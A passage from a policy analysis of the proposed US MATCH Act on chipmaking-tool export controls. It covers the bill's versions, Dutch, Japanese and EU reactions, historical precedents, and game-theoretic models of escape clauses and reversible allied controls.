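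The bill makes no exception for a partner that relaxes its controls only to match an American relaxation. Suppose The Hague has matched the American rules, and Washington then drops a deposition tool from its list or licenses Applied Materials to sell one to a Chinese factory. Dutch firms would still be under the Dutch ban. If The Hague relaxed the ban in response, it would lose the exemption the ban had earned, and the American rule would apply again.

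However, the bill would also make it harder for Washington to loosen controls first. American toolmakers would face the same policy of denial, and US officials would have to certify to Congress each year that they and their allied counterparts were applying it. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* notes that naming Chinese companies in a statute would remove the executive's freedom to approve licences for them. A partner that worries about American firms getting special treatment should welcome this part of the bill.

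The commitment does not cover AI chips, so Washington could keep licensing Nvidia's H200 while the Netherlands had to refuse to sell China machines that might help it make a substitute. Washington would retain much of its freedom over the products that American firms sell most profitably. A separate bill deals with sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips.

The test for covered equipment could also work as a list ratchet. The bill covers tools that no adversary produces in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's, "as of the date of the enactment of this Act". Read literally, the bill would keep a tool on the list even after Chinese companies had learned to make it. Dutch and Japanese firms might then have to refuse orders that a Chinese competitor could fill.

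The whole act would expire after five years, which would give partners a protection that most export controls lack. That protection is limited because a Dutch regulation adopted to satisfy the act would not expire with it, and BIS could keep similar controls under its existing powers. Still, Congress would have to vote again for the act to keep forcing partners to comply.

### What a partner would gain by matching

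The Dutch government took over licensing of the older immersion machines in 2024 partly to decide for itself which sales to allow. The MATCH Act offers it less control, because when both governments have to follow a policy of denial, the Dutch regain the job of processing applications but very little say over the outcome.

A partner that legislated its own controls would take on more of the blame in Beijing, because it could no longer say that the controls were Washington's. Some partners might therefore prefer to be coerced, which would make the threat of American coercion less useful for getting them to legislate.

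A partner that matched the American controls would, however, deal with its own companies under its own courts and spare them a second licensing system. These advantages are real but small compared with the sales at stake. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk. In 2023 and 2024, ASML had said that the new Dutch controls would have no material effect on its finances.

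### How the versions differ

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a rewritten version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which gave partners more time and American officials more flexibility. The committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8, according to *MATCH Act*, a page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. In June Baumgartner drafted another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), apparently for the annual defence bill.

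| | House bill, 2 April | Committee substitute, April | Amendment drafted in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for partners | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Licensing policy for exports | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no policy stated | Licence, with no policy stated |
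| Duty to consult partners on what to list | No | No | Yes |
| Expiry | After 5 years | After 5 years | After 5 years |

The Senate bill, S. 4281, kept the 150-day deadline, according to its sponsors. Its printed text has officials "encourage" partners to adopt controls, while the House bill has them "seek" this, but the difference probably matters little if a deadline follows.

Under the later House texts, a partner would have 300 days with the extension, instead of 240. The policy on servicing also became less definite. Officials would have to certify each year that they reviewed servicing applications "under the same standard", which could mean a presumption of denial or just equal treatment of American and allied firms.

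In other respects the rewriting made the bill more lopsided. A presumption of denial is easier to set aside than a policy of denial, so Washington would regain some freedom to license American sales. Partners would gain the same freedom on paper, but under the substitute, lenient "licensing administration policies or practices" count as a weakening that brings American controls back. Washington could therefore take away Dutch licensing after reviewing it, while Congress would review American licensing through an annual certificate.

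To keep American companies from being restricted alone, the substitute also provides that nothing in the act directs officials to adopt controls whose practical effect partners do not match. Another clause forbids officials to grant extra time in a way that would harm American firms' technological lead over allied ones. The substitute gives Dutch and Japanese firms no equivalent protection.

If a country missed the deadline, BIS would write directly to the heads of its toolmakers, setting out their new obligations and the penalties for breaking them. The exemption that Japan and the Netherlands obtained in December 2024 would not protect them, because the substitute allows officials to remove such exemptions. The Netherlands could lose authority it had already made concessions to recover unless it accepted further restrictions, which is a very clear example for any government that suspects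 a demand ratchet.

### The sponsors' case

The bill's supporters counter that partners have had four years to match the American rules and have declined. Senator Pete Ricketts, quoted in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, said that American restrictions were stronger than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last". He also complained that Beijing uses front companies to evade controls on named buyers. A ban covering the whole country would make it pointless to hide the buyer.

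FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, makes the same argument about fairness and adds that the bill would deny China the equipment to challenge American leadership in AI from 2027 onward. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools China "can't make their own chips". That overstates the case, since Chinese factories already have many such machines and Chinese firms make some of their own. But a ban on servicing would make it harder to keep the foreign machines running.

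The bill could hurt American toolmakers as well as help them. It would also extend the American controls, so Applied Materials and Lam Research could lose Chinese customers they still serve. Equal rules would stop Tokyo Electron from taking those orders, but would not restore the American companies' lost sales.

Recent cases support the view that compulsion works. When BIS claimed authority over ASML's older immersion machines in October 2023, ASML complied, and the Dutch government responded by adopting controls of its own. Korean firms have followed American rules on advanced chips even though South Korea never passed matching ones. The threat of American licensing also seems to have pushed South Korea to join the coalition against Russia sooner in 2022. No government in these cases ordered its companies to disobey, as Britain and France did in 1982.

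These successes required partners to give up less business than the next one would. Russia was a minor customer for Korean industry, and the 2023 claim affected a limited number of Chinese factories. China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to POLITICO figures that Stanciuc cites, although a later estimate from a Dutch technology site puts the share at about a fifth.

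### European and Japanese responses

The Dutch government has spent much of 2026 trying to stop the bill. NL Times reported that its ministers' visit to Washington in June was their second on the subject in a short time. They argue that each country sets its own export rules, much the same principle that the court in The Hague applied in 1982.

Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 meeting in Miami (Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026)). Days later he announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026)).

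Dutch officials also argue that the bill would speed up China's efforts to build its own machines. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the same in October. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, but supporters of the H200 sales make it too, about Nvidia and Huawei. The disagreement is about timing, because a ban could slow Chinese production for several years and still leave China with a stronger tool industry afterward.

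The rest of the European Union took up the issue at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November. The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026) reports that Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said controls between allies should be "agreed not imposed". dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reports that the EU shares the American security aim but warned Washington against coercing European chip toolmakers.

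Šefčovič also insisted that European controls were "effective" and had "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). But the sponsors are not mainly alleging leakage. A control can work exactly as written and still allow sales and repairs that American law forbids, and American firms complain about this difference in coverage.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at the meeting, according to POLITICO, as cited by Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has a direct commercial interest because Zeiss supplies ASML's optics and Trumpf its lasers. Zeiss warned that the burden would fall disproportionately on European companies. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, was more cautious, saying France was worried and would wait to see what Congress decided. Two days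 later, President Macron said that Europe "must show solidarity" when a member state comes under economic pressure, without naming the United States.

Japan has as much reason to be concerned. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Nikon and Canon alongside ASML as the bill's main targets, and Tokyo Electron would lose servicing work. But Japan depends on American protection and was under direct Chinese economic pressure in 2026, so it has stronger reasons than the Netherlands to keep any objections private. It would also have to act alone, while the Netherlands can call on the 26 other EU governments that share its trade policy.

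### What Europe could do in return

The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported on 30 November that the EU was preparing for a possible trade confrontation. The EU does not appear to have announced a specific countermeasure, but two of its laws could apply.

The older one, the blocking statute of 1996, forbids European companies to obey foreign laws that the EU has listed. It resembles the British orders of 1982. The EU would have to add the MATCH Act to the list before the statute applied to it. Its record is poor. The EU invoked it in 2018 to protect trade with Iran from American sanctions, but large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. The statute would also put ASML in Dresser-France's position, forcing it to break either American or European law.

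The newer law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, has been in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign country threatens trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt a particular policy. The MATCH Act fits that description closely, because it would impose American controls on Dutch exports unless the Netherlands changes its law. The EU could respond with tariffs, limits on American services or exclusion from public contracts.

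This would take time. The European Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and member states then have about eight weeks to decide by qualified majority whether coercion exists. Together that is roughly 176 days, more than the 150 in the original bill. The EU must then try to negotiate before it retaliates. But the EU could start the process earlier, because the law covers threats as well as measures in force.

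Europe's most powerful response would be to restrict ASML's exports to the United States, or its supply of parts and servicing to American chip factories. Intel, Micron and TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, all depend on ASML's machines. But such restrictions would hurt ASML far more than losing its Chinese sales, and would endanger Europe's own chip supply. They are more plausible as a reason for Washington to be careful than as a policy the EU would choose.

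### The bill's prospects

The sponsors have tried to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House approved its version on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Technology companies opposed the MATCH Act and the two other chip bills that lawmakers were trying to add, according to a July report republished by Sen. Banks's office (2026). Conservative groups, including American Compass and Heritage Action, urged House leaders to keep chip controls in the final text.

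On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)), and the MATCH Act seemed likely to pass within weeks. By 8 December this was less certain. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the bill too broad and thought it might be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. He still expected enough support to continue restricting chip technology. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington that week for two days of talks.

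If the MATCH Act were not enacted before a new Congress meets in January, it would lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. The threat of legislation would remain, and a partner might use the extra time to offer narrower controls in exchange for a narrower bill.

### How far the pipeline dispute is a guide

The pipeline dispute is the best-known case of allies defeating an American order of this kind, but several conditions have changed since then, most importantly what the partners want. In 1982 European governments regarded the pipeline as good policy and thought cancelling it would hurt them more than Moscow. In 2026 the Dutch government already restricts advanced chipmaking tools for its own security reasons. It disputes how far the restrictions should go and who decides, and those questions leave more room for compromise than whether to build a pipeline.

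A European government would also find it awkward to copy the orders of 1982. Britain and France told companies to deliver goods that the two governments wanted the Soviet Union to have. The Netherlands would have to order ASML to supply or repair machines for factories that make chips for Huawei. A government that doubts whether China should have those chips is more likely to contest the American claim in court or in trade negotiations than to issue such an order.

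Companies would have more warning this time. Reagan's June 1982 order took effect almost at once and disrupted contracts already under way, whereas the MATCH Act has been public since April 2026 and would allow at least another 150 days. The ban on servicing is more like Reagan's order, because it would interrupt support for machines that customers have already bought. The warning also helps China, which could stockpile machines and spare parts before the deadline.

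European companies now depend more on American technology. The turbine makers needed a rotor that a French firm also knew how to make. ASML's machines use light sources built in San Diego by Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013, and ASML could not quickly replace them. If Washington barred ASML from receiving American technology, as it barred Dresser-France, ASML might have to stop making its most advanced machines.

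But the dependence is mutual. Cutting off Dresser-France did little harm to the American economy, while cutting off ASML would stop the supply of machines that TSMC and Intel need to make the most advanced American chip designs. Washington could use smaller penalties, such as fines, but its heaviest penalty, a cutoff, is hardly credible against ASML, the only maker of EUV machines. It is more credible against Tokyo Electron, whose American competitors could take over some of its customers. The threat is poorly matched to the problem because it is weaker against ASML than against Japanese firms, and lithography is where China is furthest behind.

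American companies also have different interests this time. In 1982 exporters such as Caterpillar wanted the ban lifted because they were losing orders to foreign competitors. A control that restricts Tokyo Electron as much as Applied Materials removes that complaint, so Washington would face less pressure at home to back down.

A retreat would also be harder. Reagan ended the pipeline sanctions with an announcement. Under the MATCH Act, a president who wanted to settle with the Netherlands could extend the deadline once and would then have to impose the controls, unless Congress changed the law. That constraint makes the threat more believable, because partners cannot simply wait for the president to change course. But if the bill's sponsors have misjudged how Europe will react, the executive branch cannot quickly correct the mistake.

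Compulsion would probably work on companies in the short run. ASML and Tokyo Electron rely too heavily on American technology to ignore American law, and their governments have less reason than Britain and France had to order them to defy it. The satellite case is the better guide to what might happen over ten years, though the comparison is imperfect. Alcatel's government was willing to let it sell to China, whereas ASML would need a Dutch licence no matter how few American parts its machines contained.

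European and Japanese toolmakers might still redesign their products to protect sales elsewhere from future American rules. They would need substitutes for American lasers, software and electronics, and for chips from factories that use American tools. Redesigning could take longer than the five years the act is due to last, so a company's decision would depend largely on whether it expected Congress to renew the act.

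## Agreements that can be loosened as well as tightened

If the Dutch government adopted a regulation to satisfy the MATCH Act and repealed it after the act expired, other American rules might still cover the same machines. A control is reversible for a partner only if the partner can relax it under conditions known in advance and the leading state does not then impose the same restriction itself.

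Partners would probably be more willing to join a reversible arrangement, but they might also leave it more readily. Suppose a permanent control has a 40 percent chance of winning a partner's agreement and would last ten years, which gives four years of expected coverage. A reversible control with an 80 percent chance of agreement would give more expected coverage if it lasted more than five years on average.

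### Why an exit can hold an agreement together

Most trade agreements contain an escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend a concession without breaking the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) uses a model to explain why governments want one.

The model has two identical countries that trade a single good. Both do better if both keep trade barriers low than if both raise them, but each would do better still by raising its own barriers while the other kept its promise. That temptation varies from year to year, because an industry may suddenly lose customers or gain political influence. Each government knows how strong the pressure is at home this year, but not how strong it is abroad or how strong it will be in either country later.

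Without an escape clause, a tempted government holds back only because cheating would end cooperation for good. It keeps its promise every year only if

δ > B ÷ (B + C)

where B is the largest gain it could make in one year by cheating, C is the yearly benefit of cooperation over breakdown, and δ is how much it values next year relative to this one. Suppose C is 2 and δ is five-sixths. The agreement's future is then worth 10 to the government today. It will resist a temptation of 6, but it will give in to one of 12, and the agreement will end.

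An escape clause gives the government another option. It can raise its barriers for a year, pay a penalty that everyone can see, and return to the agreement. With a penalty of 4, a government facing a temptation of 12 gains 8 this year and keeps a future worth 10, so it stays. With a penalty of 0.5, it would use the clause even for a temptation of 1, and the agreement would achieve little. With a penalty of 15, it would leave, just as it would without a clause. (These figures hold the value of the future fixed. In the full model, that value also depends on how often both countries use the clause.)

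Rosendorff and Milner conclude that a moderate penalty for using an exit is best, and that governments will agree on it if neither knows which of them will need the exit. They also argue that exits make agreements easier to reach, because a government that dislikes its share of the gains can change it later.

Trade history suggests that governments use an exit less often when it carries a heavier penalty. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate foreign exporters or accept equivalent retaliation. Governments invoked it only 150 times from 1950 to 1994, but used the less burdensome antidumping rules more than 2,000 times after 1970. In the 1990s they made the escape clause easier to use by ruling out retaliation for the first three years. These numbers don't show that exits made the agreement last longer.

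In this model, a one-way ratchet gives the leading state an exit that is very easy to use, while its partners' exit is too hard to use. The leading state can be expected to use its exit often, as the United States did with its chip controls in 2025. Its partners can be expected to leave theirs unused until one of them comes under so much pressure that it abandons the arrangement altogether.

Arms-control treaties are a reason for caution about agreements that can be loosened. Rosendorff and Milner note that these treaties often let a country withdraw after giving notice, or expire on a set date, but seldom let it suspend its promises temporarily. They suggest that sudden domestic pressure matters less in arms control than in trade. Chip controls are closer to trade in this respect, because ASML and Tokyo Electron could lose customers.

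But the model leaves out the lasting effects of temporarily suspending export controls. A government can raise a tariff for a year and then lower it, and trade will largely recover, but a lithography machine shipped during a one-year suspension may run in China for decades. An escape clause for chipmaking tools would therefore have to limit the number shipped as well as the length of the suspension. Escape clauses would work better for servicing, which a government can stop again when the suspension ends.

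### Why a dominant state might limit itself

Rosendorff and Milner's countries are equals. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, study one dominant state and many smaller countries. Their basic model concerns financial services such as payment systems, which work better the more firms use them. Events happen in a fixed order:

1. Each government sets taxes and subsidies for its own firms and cannot change them later. It can use them to steer firms towards a home-made alternative to the dominant state's service.
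2. The dominant state demands money or other concessions from each foreign firm, and threatens to cut off any firm that refuses.
3. Firms accept or refuse, and then produce.

At the second step, the dominant state takes everything a firm earns beyond what it could earn after a cutoff. A smaller country therefore keeps only the value of its fallback, the home alternative, so at the first step it cares only about improving that alternative. Since the alternative improves with use, the country's best policy is to stop using the dominant state's service entirely. When every country does this, the dominant state has nobody left to coerce, and all of them are worse off than they would be without coercion.

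Suppose American technology is worth 10 to a partner's firms, while a home alternative is worth 6 if they rely on it and 4 if they neglect it. If the partner uses the American technology, Washington will demand 6, leaving the partner with 4, the value of its neglected alternative. The partner does better to build the alternative and keep 6, and Washington then gets nothing. If Washington can bind itself to take no more than a fifth of the American technology's value, the partner keeps 8 by using it, and Washington gets 2. Any limit below two-fifths would persuade the partner to use the American technology.

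The concessions could include restrictions on exports to China. Each new demand gives European and Japanese firms another reason to replace American parts. Clayton and colleagues also find that power falls steeply once an alternative exists, so a state controlling 85 percent of an input has much less power than one controlling 95 percent. A partial substitute for American parts could weaken the threat of a cutoff even if the finished machines still fell under American law.

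The basic model predicts complete separation, but it assumes that the smaller countries are identical and that prices are fixed. The general version predicts only a tendency toward separation. In the basic model, a concession is also a pure loss to the country that makes it. The Dutch government, however, wants some controls on chipmaking tools for its own security, so it has less reason to separate than the countries in the model do.

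The basic model also assumes that the dominant state pressures firms, while Washington often negotiates with governments. In a follow-up paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger compare the two approaches. A dominant state that pressures firms can exploit the fact that a concession may do a firm little harm but benefit the state a lot. It gives up some of this advantage when it presses a government instead, but it may reach firms it could not pressure directly.

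The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the dominant state keeps its promise. Clayton and colleagues suggest that international organisations can help hold the state to it. They also observe that the United States under Trump and China under Xi have used economic threats on a much larger scale than before, perhaps because both are less committed to the older rules.

### The two-period example with a binding limit

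In the earlier two-period example, a partner refused a control worth 2 because accepting it would have made a follow-up demand more likely, and that demand would have left the partner worse off by 4. Suppose a binding limit now keeps the chance of a follow-up demand at 20 percent, whether or not the partner accepts the control.

Accepting: 2 − (0.2 × 4) = 1.2

Refusing: 0 − (0.2 × 4) = −0.8

The partner joins. If the first control is worth 5 to the leading state and the follow-up is worth 6, the leading state gains too. It can expect 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.2 with the limit, but only 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 without it, because the partner would refuse. Once the partner has joined, however, the leading state has a good reason to break its promise, since it could push the chance of a follow-up back to 80 percent and expect 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 9.8.

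The partner can accept without trusting the limit completely. If the chance of a follow-up returns to 80 percent when the limit fails, the partner accepts as long as it thinks the limit has at least a one in six chance of holding. If the follow-up would cost it 10 instead of 4, that chance has to be at least two in three. A loose assurance may be enough for a narrow control, but a partner that could lose most of its Chinese business will want a promise that is hard to revoke.

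### Ways to make a control reversible

**Expiry dates.** A control with an expiry date ends unless members renew it. But according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, when the Export Administration Act expired in 2001, presidents used emergency powers to continue American controls until Congress passed a law with no expiry date in 2018. An expiry date would therefore help partners only if it also ended American claims over their goods. Renewal could also fail by accident. If four governments must all agree to renew a control, and each is independently 90 percent likely to agree, the chance of renewal is about 66 percent. If the control continued unless at least two of them objected, its chance of survival would be about 95 percent.

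Allies could schedule the removal of outdated items from their control lists. CoCom fully reviewed its lists every four years, according to the National Academies. American law also required officials to consider whether a foreign supplier offered a comparable product in sufficient quantity. If one did, they could drop the control unless that supplier's government agreed to restrict the product. But under CoCom's unanimity rule, any member could keep an item on the list by objecting to its removal. Allies could reverse that rule, so that each review removes an item unless they agree to keep it. Officials would still have to judge whether a Chinese machine is as good as a Dutch or Japanese one. They would have limited access to Chinese factories, and exporters would be eager to say that it is.

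An agreement could release members from a control when the leading state licenses the same goods, which would deal directly with unequal discretion. In 1985 the United States proposed easier terms for exports to China and CoCom accepted them, so the change applied to every member. In the 1970s, though, as Washington requested more exceptions, other members did too, and some ignored CoCom altogether. With a release rule, one lenient American decision could similarly spread through the whole coalition.

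It is also hard to say what counts as the same goods. Washington's H200 licences would not release ASML, which sells machines, not chips. GATT handled a similar problem by allowing retaliation of equivalent value. But Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips in one quarter, and lithography machines of the same value would give China far more lasting production capacity.

**Shared notice of refused licences.** Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven governments set up in 1987, decide on their own exports but share intelligence and promise not to undercut one another's refusals. A similar promise would protect a Dutch or Japanese company that is refused a licence from losing the order to a competitor in another member country. By itself, the promise would only tighten controls, because one government's refusal restrains the others. Each refusal should therefore lapse after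 a couple of years unless the government that issued it renews it. Sharing information also has risks. Russia has used the Wassenaar Arrangement's exchanges to gather intelligence, and even a friendly government might pass useful facts about customers to its own companies.

The state leading chip controls could pay its partners for the sales it asks them to give up. GATT's escape clause is a precedent for compensating those who lose from a change in trade policy, although it concerned imports. It also shows the weakness of the idea, because governments avoided the clause and turned to cheaper measures. One estimate put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk from the MATCH Act. Even if only a quarter of that were profit, fully compensating ASML alone could cost up to $2.25 billion. The company would also have an incentive to overstate what it would have sold.

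CoCom's unanimity rule for controlling new items protected partners from surprises but slowed decisions. CSIS proposes smaller coalitions that can both adopt and adjust controls faster than Wassenaar, and points to the "Wassenaar Minus One" controls of 2024 as a start. A small group could also let the leading state act alone in an emergency for a limited period, such as 180 days, after which its claim to control partners' goods would lapse unless they agreed to it. These emergency controls would leave China less time to stockpile while governments negotiated.

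### A reimposition clause that works both ways

Under the MATCH Act, American controls return if a partner weakens its own, but a partner gets no matching right if Washington loosens first. A symmetrical clause might read:

> (1) A member that weakens a shared control, either by changing its rules or by licensing sales the control was meant to stop, must tell the other members within 10 days. (2) If a partner weakens the control and does not restore it within 60 days, the United States may apply its own rules to that partner's exports of the goods concerned. (3) If the United States weakens the control and does not restore it within 60 days, partners may relax their controls on the same goods to the same extent, and American rules will not apply to the sales they then allow. (4) When the member that acted first restores the control, the others must return to their earlier position within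 60 days.

If Washington licensed Applied Materials to sell 20 etching machines to a Chinese factory, Tokyo could use the third paragraph to let Tokyo Electron sell up to 20 comparable machines. That paragraph's last sentence matters most, because without it the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) could still block the Japanese sales.

The clause might lead the United States to loosen its controls less often, because American toolmakers would have less to gain from lobbying for a licence if their Japanese competitors could soon make the same sales.

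Enforcement would be difficult because governments seldom publish their licensing decisions. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the institution mainly tells members whether the others have paid the penalty for using an exit, and does not force them to pay. A small office that collected licensing figures from every member could do something similar for export controls.

The members would also need to decide what happens to orders placed while a control is relaxed. From 1985, American law generally protected existing contracts from new foreign-policy controls. Such protection is fair to suppliers, but here it would encourage Chinese buyers to sign large contracts before the control returned.

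A president could promise not to apply American rules to partners' sales, but a successor could withdraw the promise. Congress could make the promise more durable by writing it into the MATCH Act. A later Congress could still repeal it, though that would take longer and give partners more warning.

### The dispute over a new CoCom

A permanent organisation could manage all these arrangements. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein proposed one in the trade journal WorldECR in May 2022. They argued that the existing export-control groups could not fill this role, because Russia belonged to three of the four and could block their decisions, and because the groups' mandates left out many concerns about China. They also worried that the habits of cooperation formed against Russia might fade unless governments made them permanent.

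They recommended that willing governments start small, by putting in writing what they had already agreed to do about Russia and then writing a charter. Their first new control might cover unlisted goods going to military users in countries under arms embargoes. Members would face fewer restrictions on trade with one another, and their exports would be exempt from most American extraterritorial controls, much as partners' exports are under the Russia controls. In return, each would need the legal power to restrict particular countries, buyers and uses, and would have to pay for more licensing staff.

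Wolf repeated the argument to a Senate committee in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed* (2023). The Jamestown Foundation (2023) also called for a new CoCom under American leadership, while acknowledging that trade with China makes the task harder now. Wolf and Weinstein conceded that China would be a much harder case than Russia, since few issues are as clear as one country's invasion of another.

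In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno object that a formal body would force partners to choose sides, and warn that Washington might feel compelled to penalise a country that declined to join. They also expect a formal body to encourage American officials to use controls for wider political aims. Wolf and Weinstein's proposal gives some grounds for expecting this, because it would have the new body cover human rights and supply-chain security as well as military technology. They rule out protectionism but admit that the line between a security control and a trade policy will be hard to draw.

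A mandate to identify goods that need control would also tend to produce a list that only grows, unless the charter gave equal attention to removing goods from it. Partners would value the exemption from American extraterritorial rules that Wolf and Weinstein propose, but it would not make controls reversible if members lost the exemption as soon as they relaxed one.

An agreement among the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, the few governments that matter for chipmaking tools, seems more practical than a large organisation. They could limit it to a list of machines and services, without a public charter aimed at China. They might keep some details confidential, as they did in January 2023, but they should at least put the exit terms in writing.

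### Lobbying and Chinese pressure

Like most research on trade agreements, Rosendorff and Milner's work treats political pressure as something that happens to governments, like a recession. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* argues that this approach misses important effects of escape clauses. Companies can create the pressure themselves. If suspending a control would be worth $500 million to a company, and lobbying would raise the chance of a suspension by 10 percentage points, the company could profitably spend up to $50 million on it.

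Controls can be loosened even without an escape clause, as they were when H20 and H200 sales resumed. A clause that lets a government suspend a control because its industry is suffering gives that industry a reason to exaggerate its losses. A Dutch company would have less to gain from lobbying The Hague if the clause applied only when another member licensed the same machine or independent engineers found a comparable Chinese one, though it might lobby Washington instead.

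China can create hardship too. It restricted exports to Japan in January 2026, and CSIS reports that over the next two months its shipments to Japan of the controlled products fell by 43 percent, and of rare earths by 78 percent. If members could suspend their controls whenever they suffered economic damage, Beijing could choose which member to damage. In the example with a penalty of 4, it would only have to threaten harm greater than 4 to make suspension worthwhile. A higher penalty would mean Beijing had to threaten more harm, but it would also make suspension less useful to a government with real trouble at home.

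Members could instead refuse to accept damage China inflicts as a reason to suspend controls, and share the loss among themselves. That would require more than the statements of concern Japan received from its partners in February 2026.

Matching American licences has a different weakness, because Beijing would need to persuade only one government. If China offered Washington a trade deal in return for licences on chipmaking tools, Dutch and Japanese controls could loosen as well. Under the present arrangement those controls stay in place when Washington wavers, which helps anyone who mainly wants to slow Chinese chipmaking. The symmetrical clause would keep part of that advantage, because it lets partners follow an American relaxation without obliging them to. A government that still considered the machines dangerous could keep blocking their sale, though the orders might go to American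 firms instead.
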